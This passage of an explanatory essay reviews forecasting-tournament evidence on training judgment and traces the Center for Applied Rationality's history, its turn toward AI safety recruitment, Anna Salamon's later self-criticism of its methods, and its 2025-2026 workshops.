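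The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is 1.62. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. The average scores in the first year, for questions open at least a month, were:

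| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The training had a modest but lasting effect. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that over four years, versions of it that took less than an hour made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than the control group's. By the last week of a question, working in a team improved accuracy more than training did. Team members who commented more were also more accurate. This supports Salamon's advice to think with other people, although the teams had received extra instruction in how to criticize constructively and explain their forecasts.

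It is less clear that reading the Sequences would have the same effect. Reviewing earlier research, Chang and colleagues reported that simply teaching people about biases is the cheapest way to reduce them and apparently the least effective. They reported that showing people how to avoid a particular error works better, and thought lasting improvement probably also required feedback and practice. The tournament's courses included questions to check understanding, and the forecasters then practiced on real events and saw their scores. An essay on Less Wrong may describe a useful method, but its readers have to arrange the practice themselves. The tournament also required at least a bachelor's degree, which would have excluded XiXiDu, so the results do not answer his worry about people with little education.

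The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for longer than 418. Forecasters could not try out different answers and see which worked, so the task resembles the choices Salamon described in that respect. But the researchers could score the forecasts only because the outcomes were soon known, whereas in her example of retirement savings the outcome is forty years away. The tournament shows that training improves judgment about the near future. It is reasonable to hope that some of the skill carries over to the distant future, but the tournament did not test this.

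### Forecasts about the long term

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the two in 2022, when it brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters," people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 short-term questions were known, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

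Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. These are poor forecasts from people with excellent records, on a subject central to Salamon's interest in the future of humanity. Participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not expect too little change in every field.

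The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the danger by 2100, outsiders would have had some reason to adopt their view, but as it was, outsiders could not use accuracy to decide whom to believe. Nobody knows yet whose beliefs about 2100 are right, so the finding does not prove that skill at short-term forecasting is useless for long-term questions.

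These results give mixed support to XiXiDu's advice to rely on data and experts. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. On near-term questions, a newcomer can therefore start from the trend and the median forecast without first deciding which community reasons best. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from those who do not.

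## From the post to the Center for Applied Rationality

Salamon tried to train people herself before she had evidence of this kind. She founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Critch was the member who had defended Less Wrong as the best existing treatise on rationality.

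Salamon's 2010 reply to Friedman anticipated CFAR's reason for existing much more than its methods. It contains no plan for such an organization, and it advised people to read, post their thinking and spend time with good reasoners. CFAR's paid teachers, exercises and in-person meetings are closer to what Friedman proposed, though he wanted local groups that practiced regularly and CFAR mainly sold a four-and-a-half-day retreat for $3,900. Neither post clearly led to CFAR. Salamon has written that she took up the work at Yudkowsky's suggestion, and the Singularity Institute had announced that it wanted to spin off a group to develop rationality exercises for meetups, schools and bootcamps. She later recalled that they had first hoped to reach hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, but by the first camps in 2012 had mostly settled on people who were willing to pay and practice.

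### Competence and accurate belief

In *Why CFAR?* (2013), a fundraising post, Salamon, Galef, Smith and their colleague Kenzi Amodei wrote that they wanted to build a community with three properties. One was competence, Friedman's concern, which included following through on plans and running a business. The others were the desire to make the world better and epistemic rationality, especially where "data is limited," where people are tempted to believe what suits them, or where the conventional wisdom is wrong. They thought competent business people were making no headway on some of the world's important problems, and that solving these would take both competence and accurate beliefs. Jim, for example, needed a better plan and would also have had to carry it out.

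CFAR found it easier to design classes on productivity and strategy than on epistemic rationality. The staff threw away more than a dozen versions of a class on Bayesian reasoning (adjusting the probability of a belief as evidence comes in) before they had one they liked. The reasons they gave were that other people had already written more about productivity and strategy, and that few participants felt a need for epistemic rationality unless they worked on problems with little data, such as existential risk. One class that did succeed taught people to consult their "inner simulator," or what they really expect to happen. The example was whether your mother will enjoy a potted plant you might give her. You can check that prediction within a week, unlike a prediction about cryonics.

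By the end of 2013, CFAR had run about a dozen workshops. When asked whether they were glad they had come, participants answered 9.3 out of 10 on average. The staff also reported that designing a class of a given quality now took about 8 hours instead of 40, but they measured quality by participants' ratings.

They had also run a small experiment at the earliest camps, admitting 15 of 32 applicants at random and using the other 17 as a comparison group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. The group was so small that only a very large effect on income would have shown up, and a commenter pointed out that a year is a short time for a career to change. Attendees did describe themselves as calmer under stress (p = .002) and more able to solve problems through effort (p = .007).

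A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the camp had no effect. Low values are less impressive when researchers test many things, and Salamon and her colleagues mentioned a much larger number of negative results. If they had used 50 unrelated measures and the camp had changed nothing, the chance of at least one result at .002 or below would have been about 10%. Both improvements were also self-reported. After several days of hearing that problems are solvable, people may agree more readily that they can solve problems, whether or not they can. The experiment did not test whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The staff wrote that "the jury is still out" and hoped to run another trial.

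They had tried to measure reasoning directly by giving standard questionnaires to people at a Less Wrong meetup. Most scored close to the maximum, so the questionnaires could not have detected any improvement. The scores suggest that people at the meetup reasoned well on textbook problems, but they may already have done so before they found the forum.

### Examples of success

In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, Salamon (2016) argued that the world has too few people who combine competence, accurate beliefs and concern for others. She said that if many people had these qualities to a very high degree, they would already be having an impact on the most important problems. A commenter, ZoltanBerrigomo, replied that success also takes luck and the ability to persuade people who are not thinking rationally. Another commenter answered that if luck matters, the world needs more such people so that some of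 them get lucky. That is a fair argument for training more of them, but it also implies that a lack of visible success is weak evidence that such people are rare.

Another commenter, alyssavance, asked for examples of problems that CFAR's students had solved. Mathematics students begin with exercises, go on to help with unsolved problems, and may eventually solve important ones. She expected training in forming true beliefs to produce a similar record. Salamon listed some exercises. Participants estimated how many minutes they would spend commuting over the next year, or argued about how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970 until they found the "crux," the point their disagreement depended on. Some alumni were running start-ups or doing research on larger problems, but she did not know of "any discoveries of note. Yet." Another commenter, elharo, who had taken the training, said that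 nearly everything useful in it had been instrumental, not epistemic.

Readers also asked why CFAR ran retreats instead of weekly classes. One of them, Xachariah, found it odd that a forum so keen on spaced practice would support a crash course. Salamon replied that CFAR was teaching a way of thinking, not a body of facts, and that people learned this better when they had set aside their ordinary commitments. CFAR had tried classes of an hour, three hours and a day. People who attended a residential event of several days were much more likely to say they were very glad they had come, and they seemed to the staff to absorb more. But people may also be glad they went on a retreat because they made friends there. CFAR also offered follow-up calls and a weekly practice session for alumni.

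### The turn to AI safety

By then CFAR was working closely with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In July 2015, CFAR ran a three-week summer program for MIRI that the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* calls relatively successful at recruiting staff. At the end of 2016, CFAR made AI safety an explicit focus, and in 2019 the motto on its website was "Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future."

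The change followed naturally from Salamon's 2010 argument, since nobody can learn by trial and error how to handle a machine that threatens humanity. But it also gave CFAR a stake in what its students concluded, because a teacher who wants students to worry about AI has a reason to prefer classes that lead them to worry. Its funding strengthened this incentive. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) wrote that between 2012 and 2020 a large majority of donations came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She has acknowledged that this caused problems when some attendees were hobbyists who had come only to learn about rationality.

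The staff did not all share the aim either. Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year in its early days, recalled that some colleagues were clearly there because they thought it was their best way to reduce existential risk. That was not her reason, and she told people she taught "defensive driving for your brain."

### Salamon's explanation in 2022

In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) offered what she called personal guesswork about why CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with problems such as AI risk. She mainly suspected that CFAR had drifted into "guessing the student's password," meaning that its teachers had learned what pleased the students. The phrase reverses a Less Wrong saying about students who learn which words please the teacher.

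CFAR kept or dropped a class according to how useful the staff thought it was, how much students liked it, and whether it seemed to change them in ways the staff approved of. Some of these judgments came from follow-ups months or years later. But the staff paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. Salamon thought this neglect was easy to fall into because checking a technique against real work is slow, the result may be unwelcome, and nobody is impressed meanwhile. An instructor who starts out doing both this checking and work that pleases students by the end of a workshop will gradually spend more time on the work that pleases students.

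She had hoped that the participants' own goals, such as doing well in graduate school, speaking better in public or getting more done at work, would provide the missing checks. But she came to think that in most of these areas, the easiest way to feel that one is making progress is to get better at influencing other people or oneself. Doing science tests a person's grasp of the world, but "being regarded as having done good science" tests it only partly. In 2010 she had listed selling and small talk among the skills that practice teaches. Both views may be right, since a salesperson can learn how to sell from each customer but can't tell from the sales figures whether a CFAR technique has made their beliefs more accurate.

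Salamon had also expected her fear of AI to keep her from fooling herself about the training, because she badly needed techniques that worked. But finding out whether a technique helped with AI safety took far too long. She could see much sooner whether participants were moving into AI safety careers, admired CFAR, or seemed likely to defer to MIRI, and she believed that responding to those signals had made her work worse. However, programs that assisted MIRI's research sometimes showed which techniques helped researchers. Focusing, a technique the philosopher Eugene Gendlin developed for putting vague feelings into words, gained standing at CFAR partly because of that evidence.

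Between 2018 and 2020, CFAR ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research secret, so Salamon reasoned that participants should be able to judge the quality of that research from the thinking they saw at the workshop. She therefore tried to make the workshop impressive. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet when she disagreed with MIRI, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent. She was hiding some of her thinking from people who might have corrected it, which was the opposite of what she had advised in 2010.

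### Internal double crux

Salamon's most detailed example is "internal double crux," an exercise she invented. Many participants spent about 90 minutes applying it to AI risk. They held a conversation with themselves about whether the risk was real, and even about whether a term like "AI" referred to anything definite. One side presented the arguments they could state in words, and the other presented what they actually expected to happen. They went back and forth until they reached a view both sides could accept, which she hoped would be more accurate because it drew on everything they knew.

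She had based the exercise partly on how she and other mathematically minded people read a textbook. A reader checks a proof and accepts that the theorem is true, but still does not see why it has to be true, so they keep questioning themselves until it becomes obvious. This is safe in mathematics because the proof has already shown that the theorem is true. An argument about the future of AI is much less conclusive, and if it contains a mistake, a person's gut reluctance to accept it may be a response to that mistake.

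Salamon came to think that the exercise often let people's verbal reasoning override the rest of their minds, even when it was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burnout and went back to work. About a year later, he burned out badly again. She had several similar stories about other people and other subjects, and concluded that people often used the exercise to convince themselves of things they already had a motive to believe.

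A few stories cannot show how often this happened, and Bob might have gone back without the exercise. Her account of why she promoted it is more informative. She says she featured it prominently in the workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. But it could have done so by helping them think clearly about a real danger or by helping them silence a justified doubt, and the result would have looked the same to her.

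### When nobody can test the training

This is a serious problem for Salamon's 2010 argument. She recommended training in reasoning to people who cannot test their plans against results, but they cannot easily test the training that way either. Suppose one class improves people's judgment about the distant future and another only makes them more confident in their judgment. Graduates of both will say they think more clearly, and some will change careers. If the teachers keep whichever class gets better ratings, they may well keep the wrong one, and they will get better at producing confidence as they try out more classes.

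People who have taken the training are also poorly placed to notice if it has harmed them. Salamon mentioned adults who had decided as children never to get angry, because they didn't want to be like an angry parent, and who ended up cut off from their anger. She wrote that someone who changes how their mind works is tampering with the faculties they will need to judge whether the change was good.

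Teachers can avoid part of the problem by testing people on questions that will soon be answered, as the forecasting tournaments did. CFAR had planned in 2013 to make some use of the Good Judgment Project. Salamon also cited Yudkowsky's proposal that people who teach rationality should have another serious occupation, and that nobody should respect them more as teachers than for what they achieve in that occupation. Either measure would have exposed a useless technique sooner, though neither tests judgment about the distant future.

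Salamon added that she was mostly describing her own part in things that had gone badly, that she had not consulted most of the people involved, and that others would disagree. She also thought the workshops had helped many people a great deal, partly by introducing them to future friends and collaborators.

She also did not conclude that people should stop reasoning for themselves. When a reader suggested that self-improvement groups easily turn into cults, she agreed. But she rejected staying close to mainstream opinion as the remedy, because she thought large parts of the mainstream also restrict how people think. Academia, for example, is good at keeping people in academia. She suspected that the true spirit of rationality had been stronger in the community of 2008 to 2010 than in CFAR in 2018, and that copying ordinary management and public relations was part of what had gone wrong.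 The mainstream's faults do not show that independent thinkers do better, but people who defer to others still need some reasoning of their own to choose whom to defer to.

### The workshops of 2025 and 2026

CFAR began teaching again on a small scale in June 2025. In *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)*, Kingsley (2025) described how his plan to teach a few classes at a summer camp grew into a short workshop with several instructors. That September, Salamon (2025) announced two pilots, in California and near Austin, Texas, in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. Fees ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and participants could ask for a refund if they decided two weeks after getting home that the workshop had not been worth it. She also asked readers to call the organization "A Center for Applied Rationality," because it no longer wanted to look like the only one.

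She still had no solution to the problem she had described in 2022. At Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, people experiment with their identities but also have to repair complicated electronic sculptures without spare parts, so they soon learn whether their new frame of mind is useful. CFAR's workshops had too few tasks like that, and she asked readers for ideas.

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He wrote that some staff in his time had agendas they often did not disclose, and that participants' interests sometimes came second or third to these. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, but he did not trust some of the people involved to do better now. He would not give details, and another commenter objected that without them readers could not judge the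 charge and CFAR could not answer it.

Salamon's fundraising post that December supports part of what he said. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had mostly valued participants who might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's ideas. She regarded this as the worst fault of the old workshops and thought the November pilot had avoided it. CFAR described that pilot as its first mainline workshop since 2022 and said it had gone "quite well."

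In the same post, Salamon wrote that CFAR no longer aimed to recruit people to AI safety or to influence AI policy. She proposed a rule that CFAR should not place large burdens on anyone without feedback showing they were worthwhile. Staff now worked very part-time and were not to sacrifice themselves for benefits in the distant future. Participants were to try only techniques that made sense to them, and to continue only if they liked the effects they could see in the near and medium term. She compared this to chess, where people learn more from their own bad moves than from good moves a friend suggests, because the opponent shows them what was wrong with their thinking.

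The rule should protect people like Bob from some of the harm that long-range promises can do. But it covers only benefits that people can observe, and someone deciding about cryonics or the future of humanity can't easily see whether they decided well. The new CFAR may teach such a person something useful, but the rule doesn't provide a way to find out. Salamon also noted that randomized trials had not verified most of CFAR's material.

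CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and needed roughly $200,000 more in donations to get comfortably through 2026. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, and Salamon expected four more in 2026 to lose a total of about $130,600. She said that if CFAR could not support itself financially under the new approach, she would close it rather than return to the old one.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was still operating at the end of 2026. In June, Kingsley and pregreene announced an autumn workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. On 3 December, in another post titled *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (2026), they invited applications for one there from 23 to 27 March 2027, which they hoped would feel like a small convention for people whose hobby is rationality.
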